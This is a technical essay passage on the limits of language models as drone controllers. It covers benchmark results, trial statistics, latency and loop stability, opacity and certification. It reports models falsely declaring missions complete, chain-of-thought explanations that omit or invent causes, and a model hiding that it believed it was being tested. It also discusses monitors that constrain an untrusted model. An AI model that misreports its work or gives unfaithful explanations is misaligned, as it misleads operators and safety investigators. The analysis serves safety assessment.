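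Australian defence researchers Crase, Pywell and Rosser (2025), in *AI Large Language Models for control of uncrewed aerial systems*, asked models to write and run their own Python code for a simulated ArduPilot drone, with GPT-4o as the leading example. Over several years of testing, the code improved from calling functions that didn't exist to completing flights. The models still could not do this consistently on the first attempt, though the paper gives no failure rates. In one case, the drone kept climbing while the model treated the flight north and the mission as complete. When a model detected the failure or the user pointed it out, it often succeeded on a later attempt. Retrying is useful in a simulator, where a failed first attempt does no damage, and Crase and colleagues suggest running every new piece of code there before sending it to the aircraft.

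A command can have the right form and still be wrong. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue*, Lim, Khor and colleagues (2025) connected small open models to PX4 and asked them to find an object and come within half a metre of it. Each command had to be a turn or a forward or backward move within fixed limits. Three of the four language models always met this requirement, yet the best combination of models completed only 8 of its 20 missions. Some drones stopped short of the target or flew past it because the command gave the wrong distance, an error that a check on the command's form would not have caught.

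The models in DroneServer had an easier job because they worked with coordinates and didn't have to interpret images. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that received only camera images and a record of their own actions. The missions included reading a licence plate and dropping a package beside a tent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 34.8% of the missions, and most of the others completed fewer than 10%. People using a keyboard completed 84.4%. Two people who had to use the same text commands as the models completed 70%, so the interface accounts for less than half of the gap. A recurring failure was declaring the mission complete within the first few steps, while still far from the target.

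Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, had the model make every decision in finding and approaching a target. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest success rate in simulation, at 64.4%. On a small real drone, it succeeded in 9 of 20 flights and Claude Opus 5 in 6 of 20. Both failed partly because they responded too slowly to follow a moving target. Smaller models often reached the target but failed to report it. Qwen3.5-9B came close enough in 63.1% of its simulated runs, but only 21.2% counted as successes because it often didn't declare that it had arrived. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes the same behaviour in another model, which reached its goal in 399 episodes and failed to report it in 201 of them.

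Letting a model correct itself reduces some failures but not others. In *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) had three models plan how a robot arm should sort objects, with 50 trials for each model in each of four task environments. When the models planned only once, none of them got every object into place in all 50 trials in any environment. Letting them replan after a failed action improved results in all twelve combinations of model and environment, by 21.7% on average. Replanning fixed misplaced objects but didn't help the models follow rules about the order of the steps. Replanning after every two actions was not clearly better than replanning less often, since each new plan can introduce new mistakes.

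### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that a future model passes every trial. How low its failure rate must be depends on the number of trials. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives a simple rule:

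*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Thirty trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%. The table uses the exact formula for failure-free records of the sizes found in the DroneServer study.

| Clean trials | Example | The failure rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One model always passes one mission on one autopilot | 45% |
| 30 | One model always passes all six routine missions on one autopilot | 9.5% |
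| 40 | The script passes all its PX4 runs | 7.2% |
| 62 | The server refuses every out-of-fence command | 4.7% |

The same arithmetic applies to flight hours. Aviation's limit for failures that could destroy an airliner is about one in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight. A million drones could share the work, but each would have to fly 3,000 hours without a failure. Each new version of the model would also need its own test flights. Lyu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, and by November Bai and colleagues were testing Opus 5.5.

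Better average scores do little to close this gap. A model that completed 99.9% of its six-minute missions would do far better than anything in these tests, but it would still fail once every 100 hours, which is ten million times too often. Most failures are harmless, but even if only one in a thousand were catastrophic, the rate of catastrophic failures would be ten thousand times too high. The model might be safer than that, but a benchmark with a few hundred missions could not show it.

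A laboratory could run millions of trials in simulation, but they would cover only the conditions someone had programmed, which may not include the rare event that brings an aircraft down. Success in simulation can also predict real success poorly. On five tasks that Bai and colleagues ran in both settings, Claude's success rate fell from 80% in simulation to 39.4% on a real robot arm, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 75.4% to 56.9%.

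Engineers trust an ordinary autopilot without first flying it for three billion hours because they can read its rules, work out what each will do and test the limits one by one. The script's 40 clean runs therefore inspire more confidence than 40 clean runs by a language model would, although the statistics are identical.

### Keeping the requirement away from the model

Some engineers reply that a language model doesn't have to meet such a figure if its authority is limited so that none of its failures can cause a catastrophe by itself. For example, if a model sends a dangerous command once in 100 hours and an independent check misses one such command in ten million, a dangerous command would get through once in a billion hours. The check then has to meet the demanding requirement, but it is ordinary software that engineers can analyse.

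Ramos Silva and Burke built DroneServer on this principle, treating the model as an untrusted commander. They argue that safety claims for an operational version could rest only on a monitor and an emergency stop beneath the model, both of which would need to have gone through rigorous safety work. They say the ones in their prototype have not. In testing, they found and fixed a fault in the altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the geofence. The geofence covers only two dimensions, and a command from another program connected to the aircraft would bypass the server.

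I find the reply convincing for dangers that a fixed rule can describe, such as leaving an area or flying too high.

A geofence is less effective against dangers that depend on the situation. The same command with the same coordinates can land a drone in an empty field or on a person in that field, and a geofence would allow both. A geofence also doesn't check what the model tells the operator. If the model wrongly reports that the mission is complete, someone may walk out to collect a drone that is still in the air.

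## Why slow and unpredictable response rules out fast control

Timing is a separate objection to LLMs in control loops, and it would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. An independent check that blocks wrong commands can't make late ones arrive on time.

### Where the seconds go

The latency of a hosted model, meaning the time between a request and the response to it, is a sum:

latency = sending + queueing + reading + (output tokens × time per token) + returning

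The vehicle or ground station sends the request over a network, and the request waits until the provider's server has room for it. The model then reads the whole input, which takes longer for longer inputs, and produces its answer one token at a time. Engineers usually track the time to first token (queueing plus reading) and the average time per output token, both as defined in *FairBatching* (2025).

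Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured a 2.46-second wait for the first token of an answer from GPT-6 Astra at low effort, the quickest of the model's five settings to start answering. None of the five produces more than 54 tokens a second, so a 30-token movement command takes at least another 0.56 seconds. The total is about three seconds, not counting any further network delay. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel about 30 metres before it started to brake or turn.

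### Why there is no guaranteed upper limit

A large language model typically takes three seconds to answer, but individual answers can take far longer. For *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent identical questions to hosted models every hour for five days and limited the answers to 512 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, hosted by Together AI, took between 6.5 and 450 seconds to answer. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 65 metres in the shortest of those times and 4.5 kilometres in the longest.

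Other services were steadier. The standard deviation of the response time was 3.7% of the average for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 37% for GPT-4o and 135% for Llama 3.1 70B. These models are old now, but customers still share servers, so one customer's request can wait behind others. In one test of the software that runs such servers, *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) found a median time to first token of 0.52 seconds, but one request in twenty waited 12.5 seconds or more.

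Response time also depends on the length of the output, which the model usually determines. Developers can cap the number of tokens, but the cap may cut off a command partway through. The network makes response time less predictable because the sender has to resend lost data, and no answer arrives if the radio link fails. A timeout limits how long the vehicle waits, but something other than the model has to control the vehicle once the timeout expires.

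Real-time engineers design for the longest time a component can take, because a controller that is usually on time can still crash a drone if it is late once. They can often work out that maximum from the code and the hardware for a short program on its own processor, but they tend to measure it for an LLM. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026), which describes a driver-advice system, ran Llama 3 models 300 times each on a workstation and used each model's slowest answer as its deadline. The deadlines were 186 milliseconds for the model with 1 billion parameters, 250 for 8 billion and 613 for 70 billion.

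*Physical AI* (2026) points out that the largest latency in a benchmark is not automatically a worst-case limit. Even if 300 runs produce no answer slower than a given limit, the rule from the previous section still allows a chance of about 1% that the next answer will be slower. A system that queried the model every second could then get about 36 late answers an hour. Ramos Silva and Burke gave the model in DroneServer no function that has a deadline, because the models it uses typically take 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per turn with "no upper bound".

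### How delay makes a loop unstable

Suppose a drone rocks from side to side. When it tips right, the controller pushes left. If the push arrives late enough, the drone is already swinging back to the left, and the push makes the swing bigger.

To calculate how late is too late, describe the rocking as sin(ωt), where ω is its frequency in radians per second. A controller that reacts to a measurement τ seconds old works with

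sin(ω(t − τ)) = sin(ωt − ωτ)

The signal keeps its size but lags by an angle of ωτ radians, so the same delay does more damage to a faster motion. What matters is the lag at the loop's crossover frequency, ω_c, where a disturbance comes back around the loop at exactly its original size. If the delay uses up all the spare lag at that frequency, each correction reinforces the swing it should cancel. Engineers call the spare lag the phase margin. The control-engineering notes *Delay and delay margin* turn this into a simple limit:

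longest tolerable delay = phase margin ÷ ω_c

A common phase margin is 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians. An attitude loop with a crossover frequency of 20 radians per second can then tolerate

0.785 ÷ 20 = 0.039 seconds, or 39 milliseconds

and a position loop with a crossover frequency of 1 radian per second can tolerate

0.785 ÷ 1 = 0.79 seconds

Published designs are close to the first figure. The simulated quadcopter attitude loop in Dao and Le's *Actuator-Lag-Aligned Composite Learning* (2026) has a phase margin of 48.1 degrees at 14.98 radians per second, which gives a delay margin of 56 milliseconds.

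Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictor-Based Time Delay Control of A Hex-Jet Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, added delay to the output of PX4's rotation-rate controller, the loop inside the attitude loop, on a 595-gram quadcopter. With 12.5 milliseconds of added delay, the loop had 22.7 degrees of phase margin left at 29.8 radians per second. The formula predicts that it could tolerate another 13.3 milliseconds, or just under 26 in total. At 25 milliseconds, the drone oscillated strongly and no longer followed its commands. Liang and colleagues also note that small, agile aircraft are more sensitive to delay because they need faster loops. Small drones can also carry the least computing power.

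A three-second answer is 76 times too slow for the attitude loop above and almost four times too slow for the position loop. Even DroneServer's quickest typical turn, 0.6 seconds, is 15 times too slow for attitude. It is also slightly too slow for the position loop, because the drone has to keep using each answer until the next one arrives. This adds about half the interval between answers, which raises the effective delay from 0.6 seconds, within the limit, to 0.9 seconds, just over it. A usable design would need a delay well below the limit, because a loop close to it keeps oscillating.

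One way control engineers can handle a longer delay is to make the loop gentler, which lowers its crossover frequency. With the same margin, a three-second delay requires a crossover below about 0.26 radians per second, and such a loop takes several seconds to respond to a gust. That might be acceptable for a balloon, but it would not keep a quadcopter upright.

They can also add a predictor, which uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to estimate what the sensors will show after the delay. Liang and colleagues kept their quadcopter stable this way with 62.5 milliseconds of added delay, although it crashed when they used a different kind of predictor. Their delay was constant and known in advance, but an LLM's delay varies and can't be known beforehand. A predictor also can't predict a gust that arrives while the LLM is still generating its response.

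### Smaller models on the vehicle

Moving the model onto the drone removes network and queueing delays but leaves much less computing power. For each token, the computer has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed limits the token rate. The Jetson Orin Nano, a common companion computer, reads 68 gigabytes per second, or 102 in its faster mode, according to *Aero-VPA* (2026). A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. It can therefore generate at most 17 tokens per second, or about 25 in the faster mode, and real programs are slower. In simulations of a robot's chip, *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) found that generating tokens took up to 3.58 times as long as memory speed alone would suggest.

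Several groups have measured speeds. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, used a Jetson Orin NX because their whole system did not fit in the Orin Nano's memory. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) and *DynaHMRC* (2026) report results for the more powerful Jetson AGX Orin.

| Computer | Power and weight | Model | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
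| Orin NX | 25 W, about 180 g | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.75–0.79 s per answer | Cai and colleagues |
| Orin NX | 25 W, about 180 g | Qwen2-VL, 2 billion, with an image | 2.77 s per answer | Cai and colleagues |
| Orin NX | 25 W, about 180 g | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | More than 3.3 s per answer | Cai and colleagues |
| AGX Orin | 15–60 W | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.6 tokens per second | *EdgeReasoning* |
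| AGX Orin | 15–60 W | Qwen3, 4 billion | About 6.5–20 s per planning call | *DynaHMRC* |

None of these is close to 39 milliseconds. The 8-billion-parameter model is no faster on the drone than a much better model in the cloud. Weight is also a problem because 180 grams is most of the weight of the sub-250-gram quadcopters that Ramos Silva and Burke flew. Park and colleagues got a 30-token answer from a 2-billion-parameter drone model in 0.44 seconds, but they ran it on a data-centre graphics card. The model would fit in an Orin NX's memory but run more slowly there.

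Small models are also less reliable. Without a language model, Cai and colleagues' drone succeeded in 28% to 34% of simulated landings among people and vehicles. When the 0.5-billion-parameter model judged the obstacles unaided, success fell to between 6% and 12%. It rose to between 74% and 96% once the system gave the model relevant safety notes and forced its answers into a fixed format.

An onboard model can also slow down a controller that shares its hardware. In simulation, *Selective ROM Weight Storage* found that a robot's control program missed 74% of its deadlines when it shared a chip with an 8-billion-parameter model. Faster memory only lowered this to 72%, because the model's long computations still blocked the chip. In *EdgePace* (2026), a simulated robot arm had 40 milliseconds to turn each camera image into a command. With a standard LLM program running alongside, it missed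 9.5% of its deadlines on an AGX Orin and 21.3% on Nvidia's newer Thor, even though Thor produced tokens faster. Drones that run the autopilot on a separate board from the model avoid this problem in their attitude loop.

### Shorter answers, batches and nearby computers

A compact command language reduces delay because every token takes time to generate. At the AGX Orin's 6.6 tokens per second, a 30-token command takes 4.5 seconds and a five-token command takes 0.8. *Selective ROM Weight Storage* describes a design in which the model scores a fixed list of task phases in a single run instead of writing an answer. The paper's comparison assumes that writing out an answer takes 10 to 20 times as long. However, the model can only pick a phase that is already on the list.

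Cai and colleagues use the model only to determine whether each kind of object moves and how much space to leave around it. The system stores the answers for reuse. In 20 simulated flights through a town, it had all the answers it needed before takeoff and never queried the model in the air, so the model's speed didn't affect the flights. Collisions fell from 1.35 to 0.45 per flight compared with a planner that treated all obstacles alike, though the drone flew about a quarter farther. The simulations didn't test what happens when something unfamiliar appears.

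A model can also send actions in batches. Robot arms that handle objects often need a new action every 33 milliseconds, as *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) explains, so the model sends a sequence of actions and computes the next sequence while the arm carries out the current one. This keeps the motors supplied with commands but doesn't remove the delay from the feedback loop, because the commands are based on old observations. If the model takes three seconds and each batch lasts three seconds, the last action in a batch is based on an image that is almost six seconds old. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers nearly 60 metres in that time. Some robots add a second, faster model to react while the slower one is computing.

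Edge computing runs the model on a powerful computer near the vehicle, such as a workstation at the edge of the field. This can be much faster than using the cloud. *CSR* (2026) describes saving the model's processed description of the robot's surroundings so that the model doesn't have to reread everything for each request. With this method, a model with 122 billion parameters produced its first token after 0.22 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 seconds.

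The vehicle then depends on its radio link. Cai and colleagues calculated that their field radio, at about 100 kilobits per second, would take eight seconds to send one small image. Text messages are much smaller, and a good local network is fast. Messages between the robots in *DynaHMRC* took 1.13 milliseconds on average. Cloud customers can pay for priority, but this still does not guarantee a response time. Bian and colleagues found that it cut GPT-4o's average response time from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds and the standard deviation from 26% to 16% of the average.

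### What stays excluded when models get faster

Any model that generates answers of varying length on a shared server will remain unsuitable for attitude and rotation-rate control, because these loops need an answer every few milliseconds, without exception. Du and Chan classify millisecond control as infeasible for LLMs, but they attribute the separation between slow models and fast controllers to what engineers can currently prove, not to a fundamental limit.

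The timing argument does not rule out all neural networks. A small network that runs once per cycle does a fixed amount of computation, and *Physical AI* accepts such a controller in the fast loop if engineers have demonstrated a limit on its running time. Small networks are also faster at other urgent jobs, such as detecting attacks on drones. In the dissertation *Leveraging Large Language Models for Adaptive and Secure UAV Control*, an LLM-based detection system took about 850 milliseconds longer than lightweight neural networks.

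A remote model can never handle emergency functions that have to work without a network, however fast it becomes, because it can't respond to the loss of its own connection. Other emergency stops are a poor fit for today's models. In DroneServer, a stop requested by the model takes at least one turn, and cutting the motors takes two, so Ramos Silva and Burke call the model's stop the weakest in their system. The server's own checks add a median of 0.12 milliseconds. After landings on their real aircraft, the autopilot switched off the motors 1.3 to 5 seconds before the model's command to do so arrived. They also used fixed rules, not a language model, in a system they built to keep drones from colliding with each other.

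Language models are excluded only for now from following a moving target, steering around obstacles at low speed and correcting a drone's position. A response in 0.2 seconds would fit the 0.79-second limit for position control, as long as the command is short and the autopilot has a safe action ready in case an answer is late. A model that is fast enough might still not do these jobs better than existing software.

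A large language model is fast enough to choose the next waypoint while a drone hovers with enough battery, or to write a whole route before takeoff, even if it takes ten minutes.

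## What opacity means and why it matters for safety evidence

Even when a language model has ten minutes to write a route, someone has to show that the route will be safe. One of the developers who answered Chen and colleagues objected to the "'black box' nature" of LLMs. People who use that phrase can mean any of four things. First, nobody can read the model's weights (its learned parameters) as rules. Second, engineers can't trace its behaviour back to written requirements. Third, the vendor may keep the model on its own servers and change it. Fourth, the model's explanation of a decision may not match what it computed.

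These complaints apply to different kinds of software:

| Complaint | Hand-written rule | Small network trained in-house | Downloaded LLM | Hosted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read the weights as rules | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour doesn't trace to requirements | No | Partly, through the training data | Yes | Yes |
| The vendor withholds or can change the model | No | No | Not the weights, but often the training data | Yes |
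| Explanations may not match the computation | No | Usually gives none | Yes | Yes |

### From a requirement to a tested line of code

Conventional safety software starts with a written requirement. Suppose that it reads: "The vehicle shall not accept a target more than 120 metres above its launch point." A programmer turns this into three lines:

```
if target_altitude > 120:
    target_altitude = 120
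    warn_operator()
```

A reviewer can trace the requirement to these lines and back. Testers then derive tests from the requirement, without looking at the code. Targets of 100 and 120 metres should pass unchanged, and a target of 121 metres should come out as 120, with a warning.

While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they reach. Engineers call this measure structural coverage. The test at 100 metres runs only the first line, so a tester who stopped there would see that the other two lines had never run. Together, the three tests run every line and make the condition both true and false.

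Measuring coverage also helps find code that shouldn't be there. A programmer might add a line that skips the ceiling when the target is exactly 999, to make a bench test easier, and forget to remove it. No test based on the requirement would run that line, so coverage would stay below 100% until someone explained the line or deleted it.

Three tests can stand for every altitude because a reader can see that the code treats 121 and 5,000 in the same way.

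### Why full coverage proves little for a network

Now suppose that a neural network learns the ceiling from examples. Each of its neurons computes something like

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the *x*s are the inputs and training sets the *w*s and *b*. The program around it is a short loop that repeats this sum for every neuron. A single test at 50 metres runs the whole loop and every neuron in it, so the coverage tool shows 100% although nobody has tested the ceiling. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, list this among the obstacles to approving learned software in aircraft. They work for the manufacturers Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

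If the network had learned an exception at 999 metres, the exception would be spread across many weights, so there would be no unexecuted line of code to reveal it. Many large language models use only part of the network for each token, so full coverage might take several prompts instead of one, but it still wouldn't show whether the network had learned such an exception.

Testers could count something finer, such as the patterns of which neurons output zero, but there can be too many patterns to test. A network with 300 of these neurons, tiny by current standards, has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

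The standards bodies SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe issued a joint statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which compares existing aerospace standards with the way engineers develop machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concludes that the traditional methods don't give enough confidence on their own. Slides from the same committee, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), compare conventional software with machine learning. In conventional software, people produce a design that others can read and audit, and the source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, a machine produces the low-level design, which people can't directly understand or trace to what the function is for.

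A network's output is still consistent with the data it learned from, as Bezzecchi and colleagues stress, so it is not arbitrary. The intended behaviour is defined by that data rather than by a list of "shall" statements, and a gap in the data can cause behaviour that nobody intended. European guidance therefore calls for a different kind of traceability, from the raw data through each training run to the exact version of the network on the aircraft.

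A company that trains its own small network can keep such a record. A drone developer who uses a vendor's LLM usually can't, because the vendor holds the training data. The record would also be of limited use, since the vendor trained the model for general purposes, not to meet any requirement about drones.

### Models that change after testing

The evidence for an approval covers one particular model. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a fixed version under strict configuration control, where engineers have to work out which evidence to produce again if the computer or software that runs it changes. With a hosted LLM, the vendor can alter the weights, the server software or any hidden instructions, and the customer may notice only that the answers are different. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) lists continual updates, opacity and varying output as reasons why formally verifying an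 LLM before deployment is impractical.

This is the easiest of the four complaints to fix. A vendor can promise to keep a dated version available. Better still, a developer can download a model with public weights and use a checksum before each flight to confirm that the file is the one the team tested. The team also has to test the model in the form that will run on the drone. Compressing a model to four bits per parameter so that it fits on a companion computer changes every weight slightly. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the training and onboard environments can introduce subtle discrepancies.

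### Explanations the model writes about itself

If engineers can't interpret a model's weights, they might ask the model why it did something. Many current models generate written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

A common test is to plant a hint in the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its written reasoning has left out the cause. Research from 2025, summarized in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), found that models trained to reason mention such hints less than 20% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites a study in which Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model made up plausible steps to support a given answer, and they weren't the steps that had produced it.

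On a drone, this could mislead an investigation. Suppose an operator mentions having flown at 80 metres yesterday, and the model picks 80 metres but explains the choice by the height of nearby trees. Engineers who believed the explanation would check the tree data and leave the real cause uncorrected.

Some of the evidence is positive. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, though other work it reviews found that a model can appear faithful while omitting key factors. Work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning also tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. This is less reassuring for drones, because a model can probably choose a waypoint or accept a command without writing anything out, so little ties its explanation to those decisions.

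Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied the question in self-driving, where the model's written reasoning can be compared with the path it plans. They checked five links, including whether the description matched the camera image, whether the chosen manoeuvre followed from the justification, and whether the path carried out the manoeuvre. On about 20,000 scenes from German roads, their starting model got all five right in 27.7% of cases. Training it to predict better paths raised this to 43.4%. Adding a reward for consistency raised it to 61.4%, but made the error in the predicted path about 4% larger than with path training alone.

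They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one, Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model, wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but then planned to steer without slowing down. Another model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls this mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its actions the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

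The model with the consistency reward gave both a suitable explanation and a suitable path in 7.6% of the edited scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues present this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three. The judge was another AI model, Gemini, although it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of a sample of ordinary traces.

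A faithful model must produce consistent reasoning, but even a perfect consistency score wouldn't prove that a model is faithful. A model can produce consistent reasoning while computing the path in some other way. Foutter and colleagues therefore write that consistency "does not certify the underlying computation".

### Looking inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal values, called activations, to work out what it computes. In activation patching, one of their basic methods, they run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. If it does, those activations carry information that affects the output.

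Relatively little of this work was about robots when *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (Häon et al., 2025) showed that adjusting individual neurons can change a robot's speed and how high it lifts. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), Grant, Zhao and Wang ran more than 420,000 trials on five robot models and one model without language. They recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while the model was processing a different scene and instruction. If the activations meant something like "pick up the cup", the robot should have looked for the cup in the new scene. Instead, a model called π0.5 repeated the path from the old task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52.1% and 57.0%.

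The researchers repeated the test on a real robot arm after moving the target object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and picked up the wrong block or closed its gripper on nothing.

Grant and colleagues also removed the instruction altogether. One model still completed 96% of one set of tasks, compared with 99.2% with the instruction, because the scene made the goal obvious. On another set, where the scene left several options open, it completed only 12%. Someone who had tested only the first set could easily have concluded that the model followed instructions well.

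An engineer now knows to move the objects a few centimetres and to include scenes with several possible goals, but this does little to explain an individual failure. Grant and colleagues write that there is no principled way to explain one in these models except by watching what they do, whereas engineers can inspect a traditional robot's control models.

Methods for inspecting a model's internals can be unreliable. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed the instructions given to two robot models. Both reacted strongly when "left" became "right", but comparatively little when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. Patching every layer takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use a faster approximation called attribution patching, which closely matched the full method on only one of the two models. An assessor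 would therefore have to check the approximation on each new model before trusting its results.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A close reconstruction means the description carried much of the information in the activations. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters for any test campaign because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in use. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true or readable explanations, and the researchers had to confirm their findings with other methods.

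### How far this is from safety evidence

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have become less ambitious about understanding whole models. DeepMind's interpretability team moved from reverse-engineering networks to more immediate problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand a network's mechanisms fully and now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Its priorities include finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

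One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tries to detect unfaithful reasoning by comparing how a model's internal state develops with the text it produces.

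An assessor of the altitude ceiling needs to know that no instruction can make the vehicle accept a target above 120 metres. None of these studies supports such a claim about a language model. They show what happened inside a model in the cases researchers examined, and most do not establish how much of the computation the method missed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and proposes a common way to evaluate such findings, which the field still lacks. It warns that partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence, and treats interpretability as one method among many.

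For now, it is more useful for investigating an incident or deciding what to test than for proving that a behaviour can't occur.

### Pilots, small networks and readable mistakes

Human pilots are opaque too. No examiner can read a pilot's neurons, and people also give sincere but wrong explanations of what they did. Examiners license pilots based on exams, supervised hours and repeated checks, so a controller doesn't have to be readable to deserve trust.

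Those checks work because examiners have long experience of how human skills carry over from one situation to another. A person who can fly a drone in a square can also count to ten, but the models in DroneServer flew the routine missions fairly well and usually got the ten-second hover wrong. When abilities don't come in the usual human combination, success at one task is weaker evidence of success at the next. A hidden fault in a model is also present in every drone that runs it, whereas pilots differ from each other. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, rejects the comparison with people for a different reason, which Bezzecchi and colleagues report is that it wants accountability to stay with the designers and developers.

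Some opaque software has already passed an aviation review. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and the FAA agreed on how the company could show that the network meets the rules. The company described the conditions in which the network would operate, its training data and its test results, but didn't have to explain what each weight does. The pilot makes the decision, and the function has a low assurance level (a rating of how rigorously engineers must develop a component). The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can presumably check each of the network's outputs against the algorithm's correct answer.

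Readable software can also be wrong. The example's 120-metre ceiling is measured from the launch point. If the drone takes off from a hill and flies out over a valley 100 metres below, the rule allows it to be 220 metres above the ground. The code matches the requirement and the tests have full coverage, but the requirement is wrong. The code also has a fault. If a corrupted altitude is "not a number", comparing it with 120 returns false in most programming languages, so the code passes the value through unchanged.

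But a reviewer can find both faults by reading three lines, and can check that a correction changes nothing else. Correcting a language model usually means changing its instructions or retraining it, and either can alter its answers to unrelated requests.

### Why open-ended language is the hard case

Engineers often don't need to read a network if they can test it thoroughly. Suppose a network that calculates cruise altitude has five inputs, such as weight and air temperature, and engineers test 20 values across the range of each. That makes 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations, and a computer can try them all. A slightly heavier aircraft should need only a slightly different altitude, so engineers have reason to trust the network's outputs between the tested values.

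A spoken order has no such range. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible orders of 20 words. Nearly all are nonsense, but even if only one in 10³⁰ made sense, 10³⁰ would remain. At a million tests a second, trying them would take about 30 million billion years. Similarly worded orders can also have opposite meanings. "Land by the people" and "don't land by the people" differ by one word, so passing a test on one is little evidence of passing on the other.

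Statistics can help when it isn't possible to test everything, but only if the test orders resemble those operators will give. The 3/*n* rule for trials without failures depends on that assumption. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects developers to cover the whole range of valid inputs with data. That is reasonable for a handful of sensor readings, but nobody can write down the range of valid inputs in English.

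The unreadable weights matter most here, because neither reading them nor testing the model can rule out a dangerous response to a sentence nobody has tried. Ferrando would leave the model's internals unverified and have a separate monitor check its output. People can phrase an order in countless ways, but the resulting altitude is a single number that a three-line rule can check.

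## What certification rules allow

Aviation regulators decide whether to accept software mainly based on what happens if it fails. A regulator could accept a language model for writing flight reports but reject the same model for steering the aircraft. Aviation ranks software by how severe the effects of a failure would be, and current draft rules place language models near the bottom of that scale.

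### From a failure to a letter

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the aircraft's functions and work out how each could fail (by stopping, acting at the wrong moment or giving a wrong value) and what the consequences would be. The severity of those consequences determines the function's development assurance level (DAL). In its guidance for drones, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines this as "the level of rigor of development assurance tasks" needed to show compliance.

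The severity classes below come from *AC 25.1309-1B*, FAA guidance for airliners. The last column shows the number of objectives a developer has to meet under DO-178C, which *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes as the main document regulators use to approve commercial aerospace software.

| Level | Severity | Effect of the failure | Usual limit per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
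|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 |
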